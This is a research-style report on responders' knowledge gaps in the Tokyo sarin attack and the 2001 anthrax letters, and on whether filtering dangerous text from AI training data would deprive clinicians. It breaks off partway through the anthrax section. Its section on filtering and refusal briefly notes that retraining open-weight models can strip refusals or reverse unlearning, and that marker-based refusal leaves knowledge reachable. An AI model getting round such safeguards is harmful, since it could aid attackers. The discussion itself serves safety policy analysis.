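# Chemical, biological and radiological incidents in which responders lacked knowledge of the agent, and what they imply for filtered AI

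## What responders need to know, and where that knowledge can be missing

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents are accidents or attacks in which a poison, a microbe or a radioactive substance, known as the agent, harms people. Responders are the paramedics, police officers, firefighters, hospital clinicians and public health officials who deal with it first. Few have encountered such an agent before, and they often start work before anyone has identified it. This happened in the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, the US anthrax letters of 2001, the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006 and the Novichok poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury in 2018.

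Some AI companies now remove text about dangerous agents from their models' training data so that the models cannot help would-be attackers. The same text may contain information that a paramedic or an emergency doctor would want, so removing it could deprive responders of something they need. The four incidents show which knowledge responders lacked, who already had it, how long it took to arrive and, with less certainty, whether patients would have done better if it had arrived sooner. They cannot directly settle whether filtering would harm the response, because none of the responders had a filtered model to consult.

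### Four kinds of knowledge in one ordinary poisoning

Carbon monoxide is a colourless, odourless gas that heaters, cookers and engines give off when they burn fuel with too little air. It accounts for about 4,000 visits a year to UK emergency departments (Jarman, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023, *Screening patients for unintentional carbon monoxide exposure in the Emergency Department*). Public Health England's *Diagnosing Poisoning* (2015) covers what a clinician needs to know about it on two sides of one sheet. That knowledge falls into four kinds.

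Recognition means suspecting the right class of agent from signs and circumstances, before any specific test. Carbon monoxide poisoning is hard to recognize because the headache, nausea and drowsiness it causes are easily mistaken for flu, migraine or food poisoning. Public Health England therefore advises clinicians to ask patients whether anyone else in the property is affected, including pets, whether they feel better outdoors, whether their appliances and vents are properly maintained, and whether they have a carbon monoxide alarm.

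Identification means naming the agent by laboratory test. For carbon monoxide, this is a blood test for carboxyhaemoglobin, the compound the gas forms with the oxygen-carrying protein in blood. The level halves every few hours after the patient leaves the source, so a normal result in the evening does not rule out a leak that morning.

Management knowledge covers how to treat patients, decontaminate them and protect staff. For carbon monoxide poisoning, the main treatment is oxygen, which responders can give before laboratory results are available. Germany's *S2k guideline diagnosis and treatment of carbon monoxide poisoning* recommends pure oxygen as soon as anyone suspects poisoning, even before the patient reaches hospital.

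Exposure knowledge concerns how contamination spreads and who else is at risk. When a faulty boiler has poisoned a patient with carbon monoxide, the patient's family may still be near it, and the patient will go back to it unless someone gives a warning. The gas can also leak in from the house next door. Public Health England tells clinicians that preventing further exposure is the most important thing they can do.

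Jarman and colleagues measured carboxyhaemoglobin in 4,175 patients with suggestive symptoms at four hospitals in the south of England, asked the four questions, and had 106 patients referred to the gas emergency service. They could match engineers' records to 52 homes. The engineers had found a safety problem in 22 of them, but in 19 or 20 of those cases (the abstract and the results differ by one) the patient's blood level was normal. A doctor who relied on the blood test alone would have sent most of these patients back to the same appliance. The questions were also imprecise, picking out only 11 of 21 patients with raised levels and flagging more than a thousand people whose levels were normal.

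Recognition matters because it can often be enough to guide treatment. Toxicologists sort poisons into toxidromes, sets of signs that together point to one class of poison. *Toxic Syndromes/Toxidromes*, a US government page for physicians, lists nine. According to FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, illnesses within one toxidrome get similar treatment. Its *Appendix B. Health Effects of Chemical Exposure* adds that the signs also help responders choose protective equipment when nobody can name the chemical. NHS England's *The management of self presenters from incidents involving hazardous materials* puts rapid decontamination ahead of every other life-saving measure in all situations, so staff can begin it even without a diagnosis.

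### Nerve agents and their antidotes

In two of the incidents, Tokyo and Salisbury, nerve agents caused the cholinergic toxidrome. Nerve agents, including sarin and the Novichoks, are organophosphorus chemicals that states developed as weapons; some insecticides act on the body in the same way. Nerves signal to muscles and glands by releasing acetylcholine, which the enzyme acetylcholinesterase normally clears away. A nerve agent blocks the enzyme, so acetylcholine accumulates and keeps signalling to the muscles and glands until they tire and fail. According to *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025), the heart may slow and the brain's respiratory centre may stop working. Lord Hughes chaired the public inquiry into the death of Sturgess, who collapsed in Amesbury and died in Salisbury eight days later.

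In nerve agent poisoning, a responder sees pinpoint pupils, sweating, tears, drooling, vomiting, wheezing and twitching muscles, and sometimes seizures. Opioid overdose, which ambulance crews know well, also causes pinpoint pupils, along with unconsciousness and weak breathing. After the 2018 cases, the UK government's *Briefing note for Emergency Departments* (2018) listed opioid overdose as the most important alternative diagnosis. Clinicians were to try naloxone, the opioid antidote, first. If the patient did not respond, they were to give atropine and call for specialist help.

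Atropine blocks acetylcholine at one class of its receptors, which dries the airways and speeds up the heart. Oximes, chiefly pralidoxime, free the enzyme, but only until its bond with the poison becomes permanent, a process called aging. Benzodiazepines control the seizures. The review *Seizure and Status Epilepticus in Human Organophosphate Poisoning* treats these three groups of drugs as the mainstay of treatment and stresses giving atropine quickly. None of them is certain to work, and Hughes heard expert evidence that some nerve agents disable the enzyme irreversibly. Clinicians also cannot learn everything from the toxidrome. CHEMM, the US government's reference site for chemical emergencies, warns that the toxidrome covers substances of very different potency and that management differs between insecticides and nerve agents.

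Laboratories can check whether cholinesterase activity has dropped, and specialist laboratories can look for traces of a particular agent. In a patient with symptoms, low activity supports the diagnosis. The UK government advised against testing people who felt well, because levels vary from day to day and there is no reliable normal range.

### Why a responder may lack the knowledge

Sometimes nobody has the knowledge responders need. The UK had no known case of Novichok poisoning before 2018, and that July's briefing note drew on what Salisbury's clinicians had just learned from their own patients, including whether colleagues could safely reuse ventilators and trolleys. Gaps remain even in subjects that have been studied for longer. The 2026 review of organophosphate poisoning found no robust data on the best dose of atropine.

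In other cases specialists have the knowledge and restrict it. Former Soviet scientists had disclosed the Novichok programme many years before 2018, but the exact chemistry had circulated only narrowly among scientists. Hughes declined to print those details, and he wrote a section of his report that the public cannot read.

People on the scene lack a good deal of knowledge that is already public. After the UK poisonings, emergency services in the United States asked for advice on nerve agents and got a refresher on standard protocols, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Nerve Agent Information for EMS, Hospitals Now Available*. Carbon monoxide gives a rough idea of how far this sort of gap can narrow. *Tips for avoiding common mistakes in out-of-hospital diagnosis of carbon monoxide poisoning* (Fucili and Brauzzi, 2022) cites studies in which about 30% of diagnoses were wrong and awareness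 campaigns cut the figure to 5%. The campaigns presumably taught doctors only what toxicologists already knew.

Health services try to close such gaps with people, laboratories, poison centres, handbooks and databases that responders can consult. The UK government's *Chemical biological radiological and nuclear incidents management*, an earlier guide for front-line clinicians, describes how a clinician reaches these sources. The clinician talks to a senior emergency doctor, who may turn to local specialists and to the National Poisons Information Service and its database TOXBASE, and through them to national experts. But this process starts only if a patient's illness strikes somebody as unusual, unexpected or unexplained.

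An AI model trained on public text could at best fill the last of these gaps. It cannot have learned from a protocol that no one has written or a file that a defence laboratory keeps to itself. Public knowledge can partly stand in for what is missing, however. A clinician who recognises the cholinergic toxidrome can give atropine for an agent that no textbook describes, and a model might suggest that step. But someone has to ask the model, and a paramedic who takes the illness for an ordinary overdose has no reason to. The same limit applies to the harm from removing knowledge from a model, since responders can lose only the help it would otherwise have given them.

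### Filtering and refusal

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns from a large body of text. Pretraining data filtering removes selected material from that text beforehand so that the model does not learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter for biology. Software searched every document for terms on a blocklist and kept those with fewer than two. A classifier, a small model that the researchers had trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then estimated how likely each of the other documents was to contain unwanted content, and the filter removed any that scored above a set threshold. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklist terms. The researchers then trained new models from scratch on the filtered text.

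The list included the term "pathogen", so a hospital guide to treating anthrax might well be flagged. A classifier would then decide whether to keep the guide, or, in the stricter version, the guide would be removed without that check. Removing it would be collateral loss, in which a filter removes harmless or protective knowledge along with its target. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls the trade-off inevitable, since developers must either let some dangerous text through or discard some useful text. Filters that judge whole documents make it worse, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise benign documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out.

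A model that refuses hazardous requests was still trained on the hazardous text. Its developers train it afterwards to decline certain requests, or they monitor what users send and what the model returns. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reserves the term "capability limitation" for methods that keep a model from possessing the knowledge at all. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists safeguards on behaviour separately. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes an especially clear case of a model that has hazardous knowledge but refuses to share it. The model gives hazardous answers only when the provider's software places a special marker at the start of the reply, and a user who pastes the marker into a question gets a refusal. The paper acknowledges that the knowledge remains intact for anyone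 who gets round this mechanism.

That weakness is the main argument for filtering, above all in open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Retraining can remove a model's habit of refusing. It can also reverse "unlearning", the attempt to erase knowledge after pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) says that this can happen rapidly and that filtering holds up better.

A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may also reject a doctor's legitimate one, but the developer can unlock it for a hospital or poison centre whose identity it has checked. Unlocking a filtered model would not help, because it lacks the removed knowledge. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use information that came with the question, and they suggest that companies could connect trusted users to a database of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmful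 and beneficial uses). It is hard to say how far this describes the models clinicians use. Most leading developers do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found none that had disclosed precisely what it removed, or how much.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The doctors who treated the patients usually write the clinical reports, which give signs, times and drugs in detail that other sources seldom match. Because these reports have no comparison group, they cannot show what a different treatment would have done. Surveys and screening studies cover more people or hospitals but are weakest on those they fail to reach. Jarman and colleagues, for example, enrolled 4,392 of 6,915 eligible patients and lacked usable engineers' records for about half of those they referred. Audits compare what an agency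 did with its plans or duties. They are good at exposing communication failures but much less useful for establishing whether those failures harmed anyone.

A public inquiry can require witnesses to attend and can weigh their accounts against documents. In the inquiry into Dawn Sturgess's death, Hughes heard 40 witnesses in open session. He states a fact without qualification if he found it more likely than not, and writes that he is "sure" if it was proved to the criminal standard. He also took secret evidence, which readers cannot check. Sergei and Yulia Skripal, who fell ill in Salisbury, did not testify in person because he judged the risk too great. The inquiry's terms of reference were how Sturgess died and who was responsible, so it covers what clinicians knew, and when, only as far as that bears on those questions.

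O'Brien and colleagues trained models of identical design on filtered and unfiltered text, so they can attribute the differences between them to the filter with some confidence. But their models were weaker than other open models of similar size, and they measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from treating patients in an ambulance or a resuscitation room.

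Hindsight distorts every account of the incidents. A chronology lists the decisive clue when it arose, which makes it look obvious, although the people present may have learned of it weeks later. Hughes warns readers that he tells the events in order but that the evidence did not come to light in that order.

The choice of cases is also a problem. These four incidents are famous because they were grave and strange, and because somebody eventually identified the agent. A poisoning that a paramedic recognises within minutes is unlikely to lead to an inquiry, and one that nobody recognises is never recorded as a poisoning. Researchers could screen thousands of patients with headaches and chest pain to find carbon monoxide poisonings that doctors would otherwise have missed. No such population exists for Novichoks, so nobody can tell from Salisbury and Amesbury how often responders would miss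 them.

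## Tokyo, 1995: hospital reports and a survey of hospitals

At about 8:00 on Monday 20 March 1995, members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on three lines of the Tokyo subway. Much of the evidence about the medical response comes from St. Luke's International Hospital, which is a few hundred metres from one of the affected stations and treated about 640 patients that day. *The Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* (Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998) reconstructs the work of the emergency services, and *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway* (Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues) describes the patients. Shinichi Ishimatsu, then deputy head of the emergency department, recalls the first hours in *聖路加国際病院 石松 伸一院長の手記* (2024), a memoir for a government archive on Aum. He wrote it 29 years after the attack, when he had long known that the agent was sarin. He also co-authored the 1998 paper, so agreement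 between the two accounts is not independent confirmation.

Counts of the dead and injured vary by source and date. The day after the attack, The Moscow Times' *Suspect Also Injured In Nerve Gas Assault* reported eight dead and 4,708 treated. The medical review *Prehospital management of sarin nerve gas terrorism in urban settings* (2006) gives 12 deaths and about 5,500 people harmed. Japan's Ministry of Justice counts 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injured, basing the injury figure on the number of people who received benefits under a law for victims of Aum's crimes. Jiji Press' *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* (2025) gives 14 deaths and over 6,000 injured. The fourteenth victim, according to Tokyo Weekender's *On This Day in Japan*, was a woman who had been bedridden since the attack and died in March 2020. The figures from St. Luke's also vary slightly.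 Ishimatsu counts 640 patients and one death in the emergency department that day, while Ohbu and colleagues count 641 patients and two deaths, presumably because one patient died later.

### From an explosion to a suspected poisoning

The Tokyo fire department, which runs the city's ambulances, took its first emergency call at 8:09. Within an hour people had called from 15 stations, but the control centre did not realise the calls had a single cause. At 8:16 the department rang St. Luke's to report an apparent explosion and fire at Kayabacho station and to ask how many serious casualties the hospital could take. Ishimatsu said the hospital could take four or five, asked the night shift to stay and prepared for burns and blast injuries.

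At about 8:25 three people walked in with painful eyes. Ishimatsu was expecting much sicker patients and asked them to wait. They were the hospital's first sarin patients, and he still regrets not wondering why three people had arrived together with the same unusual complaint.

The first ambulance came at about 8:40. Its patient was short of breath and had painful eyes, but had no injuries and did not smell of burning. The crew could not explain this because they had not entered the station. They had picked up whoever looked worst among the many people lying outside. Ishimatsu began to doubt that there had been an explosion and thought of tear gas, which criminals often used at the time. He gave up that idea too when the next two patients arrived in cardiac arrest, which a tear gas spray would not cause.

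Patients complained of sore eyes, dim vision and breathlessness, and some felt sick. They looked very similar to the people with organophosphate pesticide poisoning he had often treated at his previous emergency centre, but they lacked the petrol-like smell he associated with those pesticides. Without knowing the cause, the doctors gave atropine for the narrowed pupils and the drooling. The patients' muscles kept twitching, as one would expect, because atropine does not act on the receptors in muscle.

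Ishimatsu gives no time for the first dose. The order of his account suggests it was given between about 10:00 and 10:30. That would be at least an hour and a half after the first patients walked in and at least half an hour before anyone at the hospital heard the word sarin.

Blood tests supported the diagnosis. Ohbu and colleagues report extremely low cholinesterase in the five patients who arrived in cardiac or respiratory arrest. All five had markedly narrowed pupils, and almost all the other patients had narrowed pupils too. The cholinesterase results may have persuaded some of the doctors, but Ishimatsu does not mention them. In his account, he recognised the class of poison from the patients' signs and his own experience with pesticides. A doctor who had trained elsewhere might have taken longer to recognise it.

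### How the name reached St. Luke's

The first chemical name hospitals received came from the fire department about two hours after the release. It was acetonitrile, an industrial solvent, which Okumura and colleagues call a misidentification. The department's chemical teams had a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, the type of instrument the police later used to identify the substance correctly, so a lack of equipment alone does not explain the mistake. Ishimatsu thought the patients looked nothing like the solvent poisoning cases he had treated, but some of his colleagues believed the report.

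At about 10:30 doctors and nurses arrived from the central hospital of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military. One doctor had brought teaching material from a military course on chemical weapons, which stated that pralidoxime worked against sarin. The hospital therefore had a document on treating sarin before it knew the agent was sarin. Ishimatsu does not say that the military doctors recognised the agent when they arrived, and in his account the material became useful only after others had identified it.

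St. Luke's learned at about 11:00 that the cause was probably sarin, when Nobuo Yanagisawa, the director of Shinshu University Hospital, telephoned its director. Yanagisawa had led his hospital's response when Aum released sarin in Matsumoto nine months earlier. He said that the Tokyo patients had the same symptoms, and he promised to fax a summary of how his hospital had treated its patients. In a lecture abstract, *サリン事件の教訓* (2004), he confirms that he gave hospitals in Tokyo information on treatment that day.

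The police had meanwhile collected samples from the stations, and at around 11:00 they matched one to sarin in an American reference database. They did not tell the hospitals or even the fire department directly, and both learned the result from television. Ishimatsu remembers hearing about the police announcement after 11:30, although other sources put the broadcast at 11:00. If his memory is right, the call from Matsumoto reached St. Luke's up to half an hour before the news did.

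By then the doctors were already giving atropine. Knowing that the agent was sarin mattered mainly because it raised the question of whether to give pralidoxime as well. St. Luke's had seven ampoules, left over from a pesticide patient the year before. Ishimatsu hesitated to use them because pralidoxime can make some organophosphate poisonings worse. He knew of no paper on its use in people with sarin poisoning, and the doctors in Matsumoto had not tried it. Then a colleague in intensive care asked to give it to a patient whose muscles would not stop twitching. Ishimatsu agreed, thinking he might have to give up medicine if he was wrong, and the twitching stopped after the patient received the drug.

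That was encouraging, but it was a single patient who was also receiving other treatment. *サリン中毒文献*, a bibliography of medical reports on sarin poisoning, shows how little one recovery can prove. It lists a 1995 report of a patient in whom very early pralidoxime seemed to work remarkably well, and next to it a report of another whose doctors thought a cyanide antidote kit had helped, although the poison was sarin. The fire department's mistaken report of acetonitrile, which the body converts into cyanide, may explain why those doctors used the kit.

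Within hours, other Tokyo hospitals were calling St. Luke's for advice, although its staff had known nothing about sarin that morning. The staff said they were using atropine and pralidoxime.

### What the survey found at other hospitals

St. Luke's had military visitors, a call from Matsumoto and an emergency doctor who knew about pesticide poisoning. To find out how other hospitals fared, Shirakawa, Ochi and colleagues asked 210 hospitals and clinics by questionnaire how they had obtained and shared information about the poison (*Information Disorder in Hospitals During the Tokyo Sarin Attack in 1995*, 1997). At 145 of them, staff first learned the poison's name from the police announcement on television.

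The abstract gives this share as 73%, but 145 is 69% of 210. The abstract's other percentages all fit a total of 210, and it mentions no other denominator. Either only 198 to 200 hospitals answered this question, or the percentage is a mistake. In both cases the share is about seven hospitals in ten, so the finding is much the same.

According to the abstract, these hospitals had already started treating patients for organophosphate poisoning when they heard the name. This cannot be true of all 145, because only 106 of the 210 hospitals had received a patient before 11:00. At least 39 therefore heard the name before they had anyone to treat. Still, the statement suggests that many hospitals, like St. Luke's, were treating the right class of poison before they knew which poison it was.

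Only 19 hospitals (9%) had any medical document on sarin. Half of the hospitals that admitted more than 50 casualties had previously seen only a few cases of acute organophosphate poisoning. During the event, 157 hospitals received outside advice on treatment, mostly by fax. The Japan Poison Information Center supplied the most, followed by medical colleges. That day 73 hospitals asked the centre for advice, but they had to compete for telephone lines that stayed busy for several hours.

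The survey is the best evidence on hospitals other than St. Luke's, but it has weaknesses. Staff answered from memory, and many may have remembered the television announcement better than a telephone call or a remark from a colleague. The abstract does not state how the researchers chose the hospitals or how many failed to reply.

Repeating the exercise now would be hard. Tetsu Okumura and his colleagues wrote to 39 medical institutions for *東京地下鉄サリン事件における救護・医療対応記録、カルテ等のアーカイブ化のための研究*, a project to preserve the medical records of the attack. Only 14 answered, and none of the 12 university hospitals did. Some hospitals have already thrown away their patients' records.

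### Harm to ambulance crews and hospital staff

Sarin evaporated from patients' clothes and poisoned the people helping them. The fire department sent 1,364 ambulance technicians to the stations, and 135 of them (9.9%) developed symptoms and needed hospital treatment. The technicians wore ordinary work clothes and had nothing to protect their lungs. Most of those affected fell ill while driving patients to hospital with the windows shut. An order to open the windows went out only after technicians had fallen ill.

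Nobody decontaminated patients at the stations, and most patients did not travel to hospital by ambulance. The fire department took 688 people, while more than 4,000 others walked, took taxis or got lifts from passing drivers. Okumura and colleagues could establish how 498 patients had reached St. Luke's, and only 35 of them had come by ambulance. Even a perfect decontamination post run by ambulance crews would have missed many of the patients who came by other means, and they arrived in the clothes they had worn on the train.

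St. Luke's took them all in. When it ran out of beds, a deputy director opened the hospital's chapel, whose long benches could hold some of the sicker patients. The chapel had no windows and poor ventilation, and half of the staff who had worked there reported symptoms in a later questionnaire. Across the hospital, Ohbu and colleagues found some physical abnormality in more than 20% of the house staff. A larger share was affected among doctors in the emergency room of a university hospital that treated other victims, where 13 of 15 noticed symptoms at the same time while resuscitating two patients, according to *Secondary exposure of medical staff to sarin vapor in the emergency room* (1995).

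These percentages measure different things. The figure for ambulance crews counts people who went to hospital for treatment, while the St. Luke's questionnaire also recorded headaches that might have had another cause after such a day. It also recorded narrowed pupils, which are harder to attribute to something else. In each account, people were most at risk in closed spaces close to badly affected patients.

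Once the staff at St. Luke's knew that the agent was sarin, they asked patients to take off their coats, hats and scarves, and sealed the clothing in plastic bags. By then many patients had been inside for hours. The second part of *The Tokyo subway sarin attack* (1998), on the hospital's response, recommends that every Japanese hospital prepare a decontamination area, keep protective suits and masks, and plan for ventilation when building its emergency department.

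### Knowledge, supplies and communication

Better knowledge of sarin would not have solved all these problems. Shirakawa and colleagues found that 156 of the 210 hospitals they surveyed had no pralidoxime to give. It was a drug for pesticide poisoning, and city hospitals had little use for it. One wholesaler sent an employee from Nagoya to Tokyo by bullet train with the local stock, and colleagues from branches along the line handed over more at the stops. Better knowledge also could not have supplied masks, protective suits or places for thousands of people to wash.

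The law was another obstacle, because ambulance technicians trained to insert airway devices needed a doctor's permission each time, and they lost radio contact with the doctor at the overloaded control centre. As a result, no patient received such a device before reaching hospital. The 1998 paper argues that more people might have survived if the law had let technicians secure airways without permission. This is its most direct claim about lives lost, and it concerns a general emergency skill that would have been useful whatever the poison was. The claim is a judgement by doctors who wanted the law changed, and they do not compare patients who received early airway care with those who did not. They acknowledge that intubation by poorly prepared staff can be dangerous.

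Other failures were in communication. The police had the agent's correct name but did not send it to those who needed it. The poison centre had advice on treatment, but callers could not get through. Ambulance crews used public telephones to look for hospitals with space, and the fire department did not know until midnight how many patients had been admitted and where. The internal telephones at St. Luke's failed, so staff used loudspeaker announcements and printed news sheets.

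Better knowledge alone could have reduced the remaining harm. The clearest example is knowledge about exposure. Opening an ambulance window takes no equipment, and removing a coat takes only a bag to put it in. Responders did both as soon as they understood the danger, which for the ambulance crews was after colleagues had fallen ill. They did not need to know which agent it was. A rule that patients from an unexplained mass poisoning should undress outside, like the one NHS England now has, would have been enough.

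The evidence on treatment is less clear. Doctors at St. Luke's gave atropine before any outside source helped, because Ishimatsu remembered pesticide patients. The military notes and the call from Matsumoto mostly helped with the next decision, about pralidoxime, for which the doctors lacked evidence as well as information. *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks*, a later review, concludes that emergency units and hospitals responded reasonably rapidly despite their early difficulties. That seems fair for the treatment of patients, but less so for the protection of staff.

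### Why Matsumoto had not prepared Tokyo

On 27 June 1994, Aum had released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto. Okudera's *Clinical features on nerve gas terrorism in Matsumoto* reports that about 600 people were exposed, 58 were admitted to hospital and seven died. Japan's Ministry of Justice, relying on trial records, counts eight deaths and about 140 people injured. It would have helped doctors in Tokyo to know that narrowed pupils were the most common sign in Matsumoto and that the poison spread to people who helped the victims. Of 52 rescuers, 18 were affected, including one who was admitted to hospital after working for about five hours in contaminated areas.

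These numbers on the rescuers come from *Sarin poisoning of a rescue team in the Matsumoto sarin incident* (1997), which appeared more than two years after the Tokyo attack. The account of the Matsumoto rescue that Okumura and colleagues cite is also from 1997. The international journals were therefore too late to help hospitals treat the Tokyo victims. Japanese doctors may have had reports in their own language sooner, and the few hospitals with documents on sarin must have had another source.

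Slow publication is probably only part of the explanation. In 1995 Japan had two poison information centres for a population of more than 100 million, and no university had an independent department of clinical toxicology. The centres had no system for sending information to hospitals, fire departments and the police. The emergency organisations held regular disaster drills, but separately. The Kobe earthquake had exposed the same problem two months before the attack, and Okumura and colleagues write that the lesson was not learned. They add that a terrorist attack with chemical weapons had been "incomprehensible" until these incidents, so an emergency doctor in Tokyo had little reason to look for what had been learned in Matsumoto. However, they present these points as weaknesses of the response in Tokyo, and did not study why the knowledge from Matsumoto had not spread.

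People involved may have said more in private. For *東京地下鉄サリン事件等におけるカルテ等の救護・医療対応記録のアーカイブ化とレファレンス機能構築に向けた実証研究*, Tetsu Okumura and his colleagues began interviewing key medical and defence figures from both attacks. They promised to keep the interviews closed for 30 years so that people would answer frankly.

Shinshu's doctors could have warned Tokyo about contaminated rescuers and told hospitals what sarin poisoning looked like. But even with perfect communication between the two cities, they could not have told Ishimatsu whether pralidoxime worked in sarin patients, because they had not used it. For that he depended on a military lecture and on his colleague's willingness to try the drug.

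### What changed afterwards

The two sarin attacks and the Kobe earthquake drew attention to disaster medicine, which Japan had largely neglected, according to Igaku-Shoin's *災害医療はどこまできたか*, a review of progress ten years later. Ishimatsu says that, as a result, hospitals now expect to put up tents in a well-ventilated place, usually outdoors, and sort patients there before letting them in. He concludes from the attack that responders must protect themselves first, and he has since tried to look at each patient without preconceptions. He still lectures to paramedics and at fire schools about his experience.

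Some changes were less well thought out. A new scheme asked drivers of authorised taxis to report disasters to a control centre, because taxi drivers had radios and had carried so many patients. According to the 1998 paper, nobody had considered that a chemical might poison the drivers.

Information sharing improved more slowly after the attack than one might expect. A decade later, Okumura, Hisaoka and colleagues (2005) were still recommending that Japan set up a system to summarise, evaluate and distribute information on poisons, detailed plans for decontamination, and a faster way to get antidotes to victims.

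Before the 2020 Tokyo Olympics, Shinichiro Suzaki surveyed 107 major emergency hospitals in Tokyo and near other Olympic venues for *テロ時の急性中毒に対する対応に関する研究*. Most of the 80 that replied were willing in principle to take casualties from a chemical attack. The top-level emergency centres were more willing than the disaster hospitals one level below. Only 31 of the 54 disaster hospitals replied, compared with 49 of the 53 emergency centres, so the survey may overstate the disaster hospitals' willingness. In 1995 most patients found their own way to hospital, and many would probably do so again, whether or not the nearest hospital had agreed to take them.

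## The anthrax letters, 2001: outbreak investigation and government audits

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least four letters containing anthrax spores to journalists in New York and to two US senators. The recognised experts made the most serious mistake. Public health officials believed that a sealed letter posed little risk to the people who handled it, but two workers at a Washington mail centre died of anthrax from letters that had passed through their building unopened. In Tokyo six years earlier, by contrast, doctors in Matsumoto, the police and the military already had the knowledge that the hospitals lacked.

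Most of the evidence below comes from GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003) examines the public health response, and GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2004) describes decisions at five mail centres without judging whether they were appropriate. The auditors interviewed officials, managers and union representatives and checked their accounts against documents where they could. They began the 2004 audit more than a year after the attacks. Participants had often kept no record of their meetings or decisions, and the auditors could not always reconcile conflicting memories.

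The bacterium *Bacillus anthracis* causes anthrax. It lives in soil, forms spores that can lie dormant for years, and mostly infects grazing animals. People who catch it do not infect one another. The cutaneous form, which people get when spores enter a cut or scrape, causes skin sores and rarely kills patients who receive antibiotics. The inhalational form, which people get by breathing in spores, resembles flu or pneumonia at first. It killed about three-quarters of the 18 people known to have had it in the United States in the twentieth century. Antibiotics kill the bacteria but do not destroy toxins the bacteria have already released, so late treatment may fail.

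The letters caused 22 cases of anthrax, 11 inhalational and 11 cutaneous. Five people died, all of inhalational anthrax. Nine of the 22 were postal workers. Four worked at the Brentwood mail centre in Washington, and two of them died. The other five worked at the Trenton mail centre in New Jersey or at a post office it served. Heyman, in *Lessons from the Anthrax Attacks* (2002), counts 18 cases, probably because he leaves out four cutaneous cases that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) classed as suspected. GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2003), an earlier audit of a mail centre in Connecticut, gives 23. The extra case may be a laboratory worker who caught cutaneous anthrax in March 2002 while processing samples.

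### Patients whom doctors recognised, and patients whom they missed

On 2 October 2001 a 63-year-old photo editor at American Media, a publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, went into hospital with fever, vomiting, muscle aches and confusion. Doctors first treated him for bacterial meningitis. According to Heyman, preliminary tests led them to consider anthrax within six hours. They added penicillin and alerted the local health authorities. CDC confirmed the diagnosis on 4 October, and the patient died the next day.

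This was fast, given that the last reported case of inhalational anthrax in the United States was in 1976. Training may have helped, but the evidence is thin. CDC had drawn up a national bioterrorism training plan in November 2000, and about 12,000 doctors, nurses and other professionals had completed its courses by October 2001. CDC also sent out a bioterrorism alert, with information about anthrax, on the day the photo editor entered hospital. GAO does not report whether his doctors had taken a course or seen the alert. In Heyman's account, preliminary tests raised the suspicion of anthrax, so the hospital laboratory may have mattered more than what the doctors noticed at the bedside.

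The diagnosis came too late to save the photo editor, but it alerted health officials. Palm Beach County's health department began investigating on 3 October, about 36 hours before it received confirmation of the diagnosis. Florida officials notified every hospital, tried to fax every licensed doctor in the state and opened a telephone line for people who might have been exposed. According to GAO, these steps helped doctors find a second case. The second patient also worked at American Media and had gone into hospital with a respiratory condition before the photo editor did. On 15 October, CDC confirmed that he too had anthrax.

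Six people in New York and New Jersey had already sought treatment, between 26 September and 1 October, for skin conditions that their doctors did not recognize as anthrax. Cutaneous anthrax can look like a spider bite or an ordinary skin infection. One of the six, an NBC employee, had handled a letter containing a suspicious powder, but Heyman writes that anthrax did not come up as a possibility until the Florida case was in the news.

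By the time Brentwood's workers fell ill, anthrax was national news. The two who survived entered hospital on 19 and 20 October, and the first man's hospital told CDC on the day it admitted him that he might have inhalational anthrax. One of the men who died sought medical help on 18 October but did not enter hospital until the 21st, the day he died. The other went to a hospital on 21 October, where staff judged his chest X-ray normal and sent him home. He returned the next day and died. GAO is inconsistent about whether doctors diagnosed him before he died. Its timeline indicates that they did, but a footnote states that neither man was diagnosed in time.

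Four patients are too few to show that the delays decided who lived, and the audits do not describe how ill the two men were when they first asked for help. The official advice may still have contributed. Until 21 October health officials were telling everyone that postal workers were at minimal risk, so a doctor who learned where these patients worked had little reason to be alarmed. By 24 October the advice had changed. That day a hospital tested a mailroom worker at the State Department. The result came back positive the next day, and the hospital called in the patient, who survived.

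### Why officials trusted sealed envelopes

CDC had several reasons for its advice. No postal worker had fallen ill in Florida or New York. In a natural outbreak, the early cases usually show how people are catching the disease, and CDC expected the same here. The letters had reached their destinations taped and unopened, which suggested that only the addressees were in danger. The available science also indicated that too few spores would escape from a sealed envelope to cause inhalational anthrax. Officials accepted that mail handlers might catch the cutaneous form, but they thought gloves would prevent it and doctors could easily treat it.

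The lack of confirmed anthrax cases among postal workers was less reassuring than it seemed, because two of the six people with unexplained skin conditions in late September were postal workers in New Jersey, where the letters had entered the mail. CDC did not confirm anthrax in a New Jersey postal worker until 18 October. For more than two weeks, the best evidence against CDC's advice was these two skin conditions, which nobody had connected with the letters. If doctors had recognized the disease earlier, that might also have corrected the scientific mistake.

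Under the Postal Service's own 1999 guidance on anthrax, managers were to isolate suspicious mail and evacuate the building if anybody found such an item or a powder spill. Nobody found either at Trenton or Brentwood, so managers thought the guidance did not apply and relied on CDC. A postal manager who consulted the guidance, the scientific literature and the national experts in October 2001 would have found nothing to contradict the belief that sealed letters were safe.

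### From the Hart Building to Brentwood

The letter to Senator Tom Daschle went through Brentwood on Friday 12 October. On the same day, Palm Beach County began offering antibiotics to the postal workers most likely to have handled American Media's mail. Nobody had yet confirmed contamination at a Florida post office, and investigators had not established that a letter was the source.

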